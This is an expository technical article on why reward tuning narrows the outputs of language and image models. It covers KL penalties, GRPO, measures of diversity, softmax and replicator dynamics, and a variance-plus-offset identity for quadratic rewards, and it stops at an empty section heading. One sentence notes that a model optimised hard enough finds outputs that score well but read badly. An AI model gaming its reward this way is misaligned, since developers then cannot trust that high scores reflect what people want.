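# Expected reward and the spread of outputs in reward-tuned generative models

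## Samplers, rewards and how spread is measured

Reward tuning is a stage in training a generative model, a program that produces text, images or other data. Developers score the model's outputs with a reward function and adjust the model to raise the average score. The method has made chatbots more helpful, improved their answers to mathematical problems and brought generated images closer to what people ask for. It also tends to make a model's outputs more alike. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective itself causes this, because even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would often lead to a solution with little diversity. The lost variety matters to a chemist looking for many different good candidate drugs, but not to someone who wants the correct answer to a sum.

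### What a sampler is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A program draws one token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each prompt fixes a distribution over answers, and a user who asks once sees one draw from it. This distribution also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always takes the most likely one, the same model gives only one answer per prompt. A *sampler* is therefore a model together with its procedure for drawing outputs, and its *spread* is how widely it distributes probability over those outputs.

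A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In the notation of *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sampler draws $x_T$ from a standard normal distribution. It then draws each $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_t^2$ and a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, t)$ that the network computes, until it reaches the finished image $x_0$. Each step adds a little fresh noise but removes more than it adds. A later procedure, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), omits the fresh noise, so randomness comes only from the starting noise (*MAGiDiff*, 2026). A setting called eta scales the fresh noise between these cases, and a value of zero makes the sampler fully deterministic (*Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation*, 2023). Even then, a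 different starting noise leads to a different image. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) proves that a deterministic process can have the same distribution at every moment as the noisy one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds the condition that both the learned network and the numerical solver must be exact. In practice neither is, and the errors affect the two procedures differently.

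### Reward, reference model and KL divergence

A reward function $r$ gives each output $x$ a number. Lambert (2025) compares the two main kinds for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the older kind, people compare answers and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those people's preferences. The newer kind applies where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, and typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both kinds score a complete response, whereas ordinary instruction tuning, as Lambert describes it, trains the model to predict the next token of example texts.

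The *expected reward* of a sampler $p$ is the average reward of one output drawn from it:

$$E_{x \sim p}[r(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x).$$

Developers seldom maximise this quantity alone. A learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model pushed hard enough will find outputs that score well and read badly. They therefore keep a copy of the model from before reward tuning, the *reference model*, and charge the tuned model for moving away from it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the reference is usually the model as it stood after supervised training on example answers. The charge rests on the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average, over outputs of the tuned model, of the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned model makes each output than the reference does:

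$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{ref}) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{ref}(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The full objective is expected reward minus beta times this divergence, where beta sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. Tuning shifts the split to 90% A and 10% B. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

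| Share of A and B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, beta = 0.1 | Objective, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.863 | 0.532 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0.307 |

The sampler that never gives B scores best of the three under the weak penalty and worst under the strong one. (For any beta, the exact optimum is the tilted distribution.) Never giving B results in a finite KL divergence of ln 2 = 0.693. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives the *forward KL*, which is 0.511 for the 90/10 split and infinite for the sampler that never gives B. GX-Chen and colleagues follow common usage in calling the original order "reverse KL".

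Training works from samples because nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt. In a policy-gradient method, the training program draws outputs from the current model, scores them, and changes the model's weights to make each output more or less likely according to its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds a baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes the baseline from other outputs for the same prompt. It draws a group, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model, and the KL penalty is added directly to the training loss. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 outputs per question and set beta to 0.04. *Rewarding the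 Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers in a group are correct, or none is, every advantage is zero and only the KL term still moves the weights. A group of four copies of one correct proof therefore produces no reward signal, and neither does a group of four different correct proofs. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same advantage formula for images, treating each denoising step as a decision and giving a reward only for the finished image.

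### Measures of spread

Scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the typical case, in which the reward improves, the KL divergence settles, and each output rates highly because the repeated outputs are good on the dimensions that the developers measure. The loss appears only across a set of outputs, where it can be measured in several ways.

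- Variance is the average squared distance of an output from the mean output, $E\|x - \mu\|^2$. It applies to outputs that are numbers or lists of numbers.
- Entropy, $-\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$, is zero when one output has all the probability and $\ln n$ when $n$ outputs are equally likely. Distance plays no part in it: an even split has entropy 0.693 nats whether its two outcomes lie 2 apart or 200 apart.
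- The number of modes covered is a count of distinct regions or kinds of output that the sampler reaches. For images, Liu and colleagues use a related measure called recall, the share of the original model's range that the tuned model still covers. They map each range with spheres that reach to an image's tenth-nearest neighbour.
- Average pairwise distance starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar items land close together. Liu and colleagues generate 40 images for each of 40 prompts and average the squared distances between DreamSim embeddings, which reflect human judgements of similarity, within each prompt and then across prompts. Kang and colleagues use a different distance on the same embeddings, along with LPIPS, another learned measure of visual difference.
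- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each independent draw is correct with probability $q$, it equals $1 - (1-q)^k$.

The average squared distance between pairs of samples is exactly twice their sample variance, so the DreamSim figure that Liu and colleagues report is twice the sample variance in embedding space.

Unlike the other measures, pass@k depends on correctness as well as spread. Suppose sampler A answers each of two questions correctly half the time, while sampler B always solves one and never the other. Both average 50% on a single try. With ten tries, A reaches 99.9% and B stays at 50%. But a sampler that always gave the same correct answer to each question would score 100% at any $k$ with no spread. So a loss of variety lowers pass@k only where the variety was helping to find a correct answer.

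The other measures can disagree even on simple samplers. Suppose one sampler outputs −1 or +1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and every output is at distance 1 from the mean, so it has variance 1 and two modes. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has the same variance but one mode. Their entropies can't be compared directly, because a list of separate outcomes and a continuous density use different scales. One fix is to replace the two points with narrow normal peaks of standard deviation 0.1, centred at ±0.995 to keep the total variance at 1. The two-peaked sampler then has an entropy of about −0.19 nats (densities can have negative entropy), lower than the normal distribution's 1.42, even though it has more modes and the same variance.

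Average pairwise distance can be high even when many items are duplicates. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a unit square. Putting four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a layout that most people would call more diverse gets 0.71. They propose that a diversity measure should rise whenever any two items move apart, give a lower score for a duplicate than for any non-duplicate in its place, and change continuously. None of the existing measures they reviewed meets all three conditions. They constructed two that do, but both take too much computation for practical use.

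Measures of diversity can disagree in real training runs. When GX-Chen and colleagues tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on user conversations with GRPO, a measure of variety in short word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while variety of meaning, measured from embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Liu and colleagues compared two methods for tuning image models, GARDO and Nabla-GFlowNet, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, a reward learned from human preferences. GARDO's outputs were more diverse by DreamSim distance (0.457 against 0.419), but less diverse by recall (0.267 against 0.296) and by Vendi score, an estimate of the effective number of distinct items (42.1 against 44.2). A claim that one method "preserves diversity" better than another therefore means little unless the measure is stated.

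### Three meanings of mode collapse

The term *mode collapse* became common with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier family of image generators. It originally meant that whole modes disappear. In *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a generator that is trained on all ten handwritten digits but never produces some of them.

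They distinguish missing digits from narrowing within a mode, where every digit appears but only in a few styles of handwriting. Counting digit classes detects missing digits but not narrowing. Variance can also miss narrowing. In the two-peaked sampler above, 0.99 of the variance comes from the distance between the peaks and 0.01 from the width of each peak. Losing one peak would cut the variance from 1 to 0.01, while shrinking both peaks to points would cut it only to 0.99. According to *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026), the two failures also respond to different remedies during training.

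In the third sense, a model gives nearly the same output each time a prompt is repeated. *DiverGAN* (2021) already uses the term this way, for text-to-image generators whose pictures for one caption look identical, and this sense now dominates in writing on language models. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) takes its title from a story that language models keep producing, about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models by asking for words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families.

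*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which, after preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, each got answers with only one meaning. Many factual questions have one right answer, so users would want some of that agreement. The comparison between training stages is more informative, because supervised training had preserved the diversity of answers and preference training reduced it.

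Pooling outputs over many prompts can completely hide this third kind of collapse. A sampler that gives only one answer to each of a thousand prompts has no spread on any of them, but its thousand answers may differ as widely as the prompts do. Pooling can also reveal repetition that individual users miss. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) applies the term "collapse" to 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The poems look fresh to single users, and the stock words, opening phrases and rhymes become apparent only across the whole collection. This is closer to narrowing within a mode than to repeating an answer.

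The senses can coincide when there is one prompt and very few good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reply with either "1" or "2" and gave the same reward for both. They used the ordinary KL penalty and repeated the training with several values of beta and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually "1", which it was already more likely to give before tuning.

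## Why maximising expected reward concentrates a sampler

The model that settled on "1" lost no reward by doing so, because "2" would have earned exactly the same. When a model has a very good answer and a slightly better one, any probability on the weaker answer lowers expected reward, so the objective alone explains why the sampler concentrates. When answers tie exactly, the sampler concentrates because of how training moves the probabilities.

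### Expected reward is linear in the probabilities

Expected reward, $J(p) = \sum_i p_i r_i$, is a weighted average of the rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest one. A sampler reaches that maximum exactly when every output it gives has the highest reward. If one output is strictly best, the only optimal sampler always gives that output, so its outputs have no spread. If several outputs tie for best, every mixture of them is optimal.

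Moving a share $s$ of probability from output $i$ to output $j$ changes $J$ by $s(r_j - r_i)$, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Concentrating probability on the best output therefore has no diminishing returns, since the last percentage point moved there from a given output adds as much to $J$ as the first.

Suppose three outputs have rewards 1.00, 0.99 and 0. Always giving the first yields an expected reward of 1.00, and an even split between the first two yields 0.995. Giving the first output but substituting the worthless third once in 200 draws also yields 0.995. A user might gladly accept the even split and resent the occasional worthless output, but the two samplers have the same expected reward, and both score below the one that always gives the first output. The even split has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so it would score highest only if the objective added a bonus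 of more than 0.0072 per nat (0.005/0.693), and expected reward includes no such bonus.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls maximising expected reward alone a flawed objective for tuning language models because it turns the model into a degenerate distribution. That holds when one output is strictly best, as is usual with a learned reward model, whose scores rarely tie exactly, but not when a program marks answers right or wrong, because every correct answer then scores 1. For such rewards, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any sampler that gives only correct answers is a global maximum, whether it repeats one answer, spreads evenly over all of them or does anything in between. Which of these samplers the developers get therefore depends on the training process.

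### How gradient ascent separates two outcomes

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, and exponentially fast, even with perfect exploration and even among outcomes with equal rewards. Their proof uses a stripped-down sampler that picks one of a finite list of outcomes. Each outcome $i$ has an adjustable number $z_i$, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

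$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Raising $z_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at rate $p_i(1 - p_i)$ and reduces every other $p_k$ at rate $p_i p_k$. The effect on expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{k \neq i} p_i p_k r_k = p_i (r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i,$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward and $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$ over that average. Gradient flow is the idealised version of training in which the steps are tiny and the gradients exact, so that $z_i$ changes at rate $p_i a_i$. The normalising sum cancels from the ratio of two probabilities, which leaves $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$ and

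$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

With rewards (1, 1, 0) and starting probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the average reward is 0.7, the advantages are (0.3, 0.3, −0.7), and the logits move at rates (0.12, 0.09, −0.21). The first two outcomes are equally good, but the log of the ratio of their probabilities grows at rate 0.03 because the first started out more common. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the factor $p_i$, because a sampler produces a common outcome more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. They describe a loop in which the larger update makes the outcome even more common.

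The loop runs only for outcomes with above-average reward. When two equally bad outcomes have the same negative advantage, the logit of the more common one falls faster, so their probabilities converge. The loop can also favour a suboptimal outcome for a while. With rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the average reward is 0.64, and the second-best outcome's logit rises at a rate of 0.156, compared with 0.036 for the best outcome.

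### Whether collapse is inevitable and exponential

Sinha and colleagues write that even when rewards are equal, the more likely outcome receives the larger update. But if all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change, however unequal they are at the start. The equation is correct, but it supports their claim only when a third, worse outcome keeps the average reward below that of the other two, and the update shrinks as that worse outcome disappears.

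They also write that the initial values of $p_i a_i$ determine which outcome wins. But Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse the same flow and prove that every outcome with less than the highest reward eventually vanishes, so the 0.9 outcome in the example above loses its early lead. The starting point matters only among outcomes tied for the highest reward, where the ratio of the more likely to the less likely always increases.

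Their proof uses a change of variable that also gives the speed. Let $v_i = e^{-z_i}$ and $Z = \sum_k 1/v_k$, so that $p_i = 1/(v_i Z)$. Then

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -v_i p_i a_i = -\frac{a_i}{Z}.$$

Two tied outcomes have the same advantage, so their values of $v$ fall at the same speed and the difference $c = v_2 - v_1$ never changes. The ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} = \frac{v_1}{v_2} = \frac{v_1}{v_1 + c}.$$

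The updates $p_i a_i$ add up to zero over all outcomes, so the sum of the logits stays fixed, and so does the product $P = v_1 v_2 v_3$. As the probability of the bad third outcome goes to zero, $v_3$ grows without limit. Since $v_2$ can't fall below $c$, $v_1$ must shrink to zero, and so must the ratio $v_1/v_2$. The probability of the tied outcome that started behind therefore goes to zero.

For the rate, consider a late stage at which the first outcome has nearly all the probability. Then $Z \approx 1/v_1$ and $v_1 \approx P/(c v_3)$, so $v_3$ grows at rate $1/Z \approx P/(c v_3)$. Solving this gives $v_3 \approx \sqrt{2Pt/c}$, and therefore

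$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{P}{2c^3 t}}, \qquad p_3 \approx \frac{1}{2t}.$$

From the starting point (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), $c$ is 5/6, $P$ is 1/0.036, and the ratio is roughly $\sqrt{24/t}$. Integrating the equations without the approximation gives:

| Time | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | Ratio $p_2/p_1$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.700 |
| 26 | 0.649 | 0.324 | 0.027 | 0.50 | 0.973 |
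| 2,190 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.9997 |
| 240,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 0.999998 |

Reducing the ratio tenfold takes about a hundred times as long, whereas under exponential decay each tenfold reduction would add only a fixed amount of time. The second outcome gains probability at first, because both good outcomes take probability from the bad one. By time 26 the sampler has made nine tenths of the possible improvement in expected reward, and the second outcome still has almost a third of the probability. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would therefore see little collapse from this cause.

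GRPO speeds this up by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the model improves. In the idealised flow, the sampler follows the same path but moves along it faster, so the ratio falls like $1/t$ instead of $1/\sqrt t$, which is still a power law.

Unequal rewards do not produce exponential collapse under this flow either. For two outcomes whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the log-ratio of their probabilities grows at rate $2\Delta p_1 p_2$, which shrinks to zero as either probability approaches zero. In the long run, the odds in favour of the better outcome grow linearly with time. Going from an even split to 99:1 takes about $54/\Delta$ units of time, or 5,400 units when the rewards are 1.00 and 0.99.

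Sinha and colleagues also say that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL regularisation, "as long as the objective remains expected return", but either addition changes the objective. With an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, the rate for $z_i$ becomes $p_i\,(a_i - \tau(\ln p_i + H))$, where $H$ is the sampler's entropy. This rate is zero for every outcome only when $r_i - \tau \ln p_i$ is the same for all of them, so outcomes with equal rewards must then have equal probabilities. A KL penalty would instead pull the ratio of their probabilities towards the reference model's ratio, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues still expect concentration with equal rewards. The entropy bonus may also be too weak to matter over a real training run.

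### The update equation as a suspect

Before these proofs, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) argued in the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that the formula for the advantage can make training reinforce one answer without limit. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The training program keeps a running estimate of the average reward and resets it to the latest reward after each draw. Whenever "wedding" follows "party", the estimate is 0.5, so "wedding" gets an advantage of 0.5 and its logit rises again. This can repeat forever, and the probability of "wedding" tends to 1.

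One commenter replied that the oscillation came from the example's learning rate of 1, and that oscillating estimates do not cause a policy to collapse. The gradient flow supports the second point. It uses the exact average reward at every moment, so nothing oscillates, but "party" still vanishes because its reward is lower. Another commenter doubted that collapse was always a fault, arguing that if saving a life had a reward of +10 and a murder −10, nobody would want the model to keep producing both.

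TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn proposed measuring each reward against an estimate for the particular action taken. In the simple example, the total reinforcement is then finite and the model settles at about 62% "wedding". When they tried this on a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, the model kept a mixed strategy, but the results varied between trials and the strategy may have been drifting towards a uniform choice. TurnTrout later added a note that new evidence had made him think human-feedback training was less responsible for collapse in language models than he had believed.

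### Replicator dynamics and the variance of reward

Ordinary gradient ascent treats equal changes in the logits as equally large steps, but a change of 0.1 in a logit matters much more to a common outcome than to a rare one. *Natural* gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far it changes the distribution itself. As Barzdukas and colleagues note, this removes the extra factor of $p_i$ and gives the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

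$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i a_i, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = a_i - a_j = r_i - r_j.$$

Outcomes with equal rewards now keep the same ratio of probabilities. If the sampler starts at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) with rewards (1, 1, 0), the first two probabilities stay at 4:3 while the third falls to zero, and the sampler ends at about (0.571, 0.429, 0). When rewards differ, the odds in favour of the higher-reward outcome grow exponentially. With rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the odds grow as $e^{0.01t}$ and go from even to 99:1 in about 460 units of time.

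Sinha and colleagues state in their abstract that the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference. This describes the replicator equation, but their theorem gives the softmax flow. Their claim therefore combines two different dynamics. The replicator equation produces exponential divergence but never separates ties, while the softmax flow separates ties following a power law. With unequal rewards, both flows end at the single best outcome, as the linear objective requires. With ties, the result depends on how the sampler turns its parameters into probabilities and on how training measures a step.

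Researchers have derived both flows to describe real training methods. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) assigns the softmax flow to plain GRPO and the replicator flow to GRPO with KL regularisation, in which each small step multiplies a probability by an exponential factor and renormalises. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies GRPO and two relatives, GSPO and DAPO, and finds that individual solutions sharing a strategy follow replicator dynamics to first order. A language model has no separate logit for each complete answer. Its answers share billions of weights, and neither equation captures how reinforcing one answer changes the probabilities of others through those weights.

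The replicator equation also gives a simple law for the speed of learning:

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i r_i p_i a_i = \sum_i p_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The middle step uses the fact that the advantages average to zero. Expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward across the sampler's outputs. In the running example, the variance starts at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Once only 1% of outputs are bad, it is 0.0099, and learning has slowed by a factor of 21. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of reward, so the rate equals the standard deviation instead. This falls from 0.46 to 0.10 over the same period, so learning slows by a factor of only about 4.6.

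A sampler thus improves by using up differences in reward among its outputs. The variance in this law is the variance of the rewards, which can be zero while the outputs remain just as varied. So the law explains why a sampler with no spread can't learn, but it doesn't imply that learning must remove all spread.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found a matching law where nobody computes a gradient of the reward. They had image services in mind, where a user sees several pictures, often four, and keeps one. The kept pictures go online and end up in the training data of the next model. In their analysis, the user chooses among $K$ independent outputs with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and the next model learns the distribution of chosen outputs perfectly. Their lemma states that each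 round of retraining raises the average of $e^r$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach. If a model gives two pictures equally often, with rewards 1 and 0, and users choose from four, the average of $e^r$ starts at 1.86 and the lemma guarantees at least 2.06 after one round. Working through the possible groups of four gives 2.17, as the better picture's share rises from 50% to 68%.

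The guaranteed gain shrinks with the variance of $e^r$, which Ferbach and colleagues prove goes to zero. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, one round multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and renormalises, which is a replicator step in discrete time. If the first model gives the highest-reward outputs positive probability, the process converges to that model's distribution restricted to those outputs, so their relative frequencies stay the same. Ferbach and colleagues describe the result as a loss of diversity and a collapse to the highest-reward samples. The severity depends on how many outputs share the top reward, and with a finely graded reward there may be only one.

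### What happens with a finite number of samples

Under the exact flows, a sampler concentrates among equally rewarded outputs too slowly to explain the collapses that experimenters report. Sinha and colleagues trained a model with GRPO to move through a grid with two end points of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model found both early in training, then rapidly concentrated on the first until nearly all samples ended there, despite an entropy bonus. If every path were equally likely at the start, the first end point would start with a 5 to 1 lead. The theory predicts that such a lead will grow, but not that it will grow quickly.

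Training uses only a few sampled outputs at a time, which the exact flow does not account for. In a softmax sampler trained with GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero, so an outcome that does not appear in the group keeps its logit while the logits of the correct outcomes that do appear go up. The absent outcome therefore loses probability even if it is just as good. An outcome with probability $p = 0.001$ has a 6% chance of appearing in a group of $K = 64$ draws and a 0.8% chance in a group of 8. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once $p$ is far below $1/K$.

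That claim is too strong for unlimited training. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling and clipping, sampled gradients match the exact gradient on average, because a rare outcome has a correspondingly large effect on the gradient in the few groups where it appears. But a sufficiently rare outcome may never be sampled before a training run ends.

Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism on a softmax sampler with a short list of outputs, three of them correct, where they could read off every probability during training. They used no KL penalty. GRPO amplified whichever correct output started out most likely until it had most of the probability. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, chance differences in the first groups separated them, and the sampler collapsed to an arbitrary one. The exact flow would have kept them equally likely, so the sampling must have started the separation.

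They also derive the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct outputs in one update. It is proportional to $A^+(p_1 - p_2)$, where $A^+$ is the advantage that all correct outputs share. This has the same form as the softmax flow, and it also shrinks as the share of correct outputs approaches one. In a group of 64, $A^+$ is 1.73 when a quarter of the answers are correct but only 0.13 when 63 are.

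A policy gradient without a baseline has no such brake. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse a basic version that gives reward 1 to each correct output and 0 to each wrong one. The task is to find a path through a network, one node at a time, and several next nodes may be valid. They assume that the model's choice depends only on the current node and the target. They prove that once invalid nodes have zero probability, so that every path earns the full reward, the KL divergence from a uniform choice over the valid nodes to the model's actual choice never decreases, on average, from one update to the next.

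The proof relies only on noise. When every path is correct, the expected change in each logit is zero. But the logarithm of the softmax normalising sum, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, is convex, so random movement in the logits raises its average. The average log-probability of the valid nodes must then fall, so the choice among them becomes less even.

An example with two valid nodes, each with probability 0.5, shows this. If we draw one path and take a step of size 1, the logit of the chosen node rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, which moves the probabilities to 73% and 27%. Each node is equally likely to be chosen, so averaged over many runs each still has probability 50%, but in every run the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.582 nats. Further draws can undo the imbalance, but the theorem shows that on average they increase it.

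Wang and colleagues then trained a one-layer transformer on a random directed graph of 100 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.15. The training set contained about a fifth of the connected start-and-target pairs. The model first learned from ten random-walk paths for each of these pairs, and then trained by policy gradient. To measure diversity, they sampled 100 answers per pair and counted the distinct correct paths. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% and stayed there, while the number of distinct correct paths kept falling until only one per pair remained. This continued decline is hard to attribute to the objective, because expected reward could not rise any further once accuracy had reached 100%.

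With a KL penalty, the model kept more paths, and a stronger penalty kept more still, but accuracy on the training pairs was lower. Without the penalty, the model's accuracy on pairs it had never trained on improved at first, then declined as training continued and the paths ran out.

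## How variance and mean offset set the expected quadratic reward

A path through a graph is either valid or not, and an invalid path earns no reward however close it comes, but an estimated temperature or the brightness of a picture can be nearly right. When the reward falls smoothly with distance from a best output, spread lowers the expected reward. For a quadratic reward, a few lines of algebra give the exact reduction.

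### The identity and its proof

Suppose a sampler outputs a number $x$ with mean $\mu$ and finite variance, and the reward is $r(x) = -(x-c)^2$, where $c$ is the target. The distance from an output to the target splits into two parts:

$$x - c = (x - \mu) + (\mu - c).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(x-c)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + 2(\mu - c)(x - \mu) + (\mu - c)^2.$$

Now average over the sampler's outputs. The average of $(x-\mu)^2$ is the variance, by definition. The cross term vanishes, because $2(\mu-c)$ is a constant and $x-\mu$ averages to zero. The last term is a constant and stays as it is. So

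$$E[r(x)] = -\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + (\mu-c)^2\right).$$

The highest possible reward is 0, and the expected reward falls below it by exactly the variance plus the squared mean offset. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, even if it is lopsided or has several peaks. Statisticians use the same identity to split mean squared error into variance and squared bias.

Take a sampler with mean 0 and variance 1, and a target of 1:

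| Change to the sampler | Variance | Squared offset | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Move the mean to 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remove the variance | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the quadratic reward, a sampler centred on the target with variance 1 has the same expected reward as one that always misses by exactly 1. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward and a standard normal starting distribution in its theorems on diffusion models. The tuning parameter there shifts only the mean, so it can recover only about half of the shortfall.

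Samplers with the same expected reward lie on a semicircle when the signed offset $\mu - c$ is plotted on the horizontal axis and the standard deviation $s$ on the vertical axis. All samplers with expected reward $-R^2$ satisfy $(\mu-c)^2 + s^2 = R^2$, and since $s$ can't be negative, the semicircle is the upper half of a circle of radius $R$. For example, the expected reward is −1 for a sampler with offset 0 and standard deviation 1, one with offset 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, and one with offset 1 and standard deviation 0.

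The variance and the squared mean offset add, so reducing the variance by one unit raises the expected reward by one unit, however far the mean is from the target. With an offset of 3 and a variance of 1, removing the variance raises the reward from −10 to −9; with no offset, it raises the reward from −1 to 0. The effect of a change in standard deviation, however, depends on the starting value. An increase from 0 to 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.01, while an increase from 1 to 1.1 lowers it by 0.21, so a small amount of spread reduces the reward very little.

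Gradient training will narrow such a sampler even if its mean starts on target. For a normal sampler with adjustable mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the slope of the expected reward is $-2(\mu-c)$ in $\mu$ and $-2s$ in $s$, so under gradient flow the offset and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion to $e^{-2t}$. If both start at 1, both are 0.135 at time 1, and the expected reward has risen from −2 to −0.037. If training adjusts the logarithm of $s$ instead, then $ds/dt = -2s^3$, and in the long run the standard deviation falls only as $1/(2\sqrt t)$. The choice of parameters changes the speed, as it did for a list of outcomes, but the variance goes to zero either way because there is only one best output.

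### Many coordinates

An image or an embedding has many coordinates. If $x$ and $c$ are vectors and $r(x) = -\|x-c\|^2$, the squared distance is a sum over coordinates, and the identity applies to each one. Adding up the results gives

$$-E[r(x)] = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu - c\|^2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the variances of the individual coordinates.

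The variance term usually grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, each with variance 1, and the offset has length 10. The shortfall is 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, and variance accounts for about 91% of it. If the offset is the same in every coordinate, each mean is off by about 0.32 standard deviations. Moving the mean to the target or cutting every variance by a tenth would each gain 100 units of reward. The offset would need a length of about 31.6 to account for half of the shortfall.

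Correlations between coordinates appear only in the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, so they don't affect its trace or the expected reward. If the 1,000 coordinates vary independently, the outputs spread out in all 1,000 dimensions. If the coordinates all move together, the outputs lie on a single line. The trace is 1,000 in both cases, so the spread lowers the expected reward by the same amount, although most people would call the first sampler far more diverse.

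### Coordinates that the reward ignores

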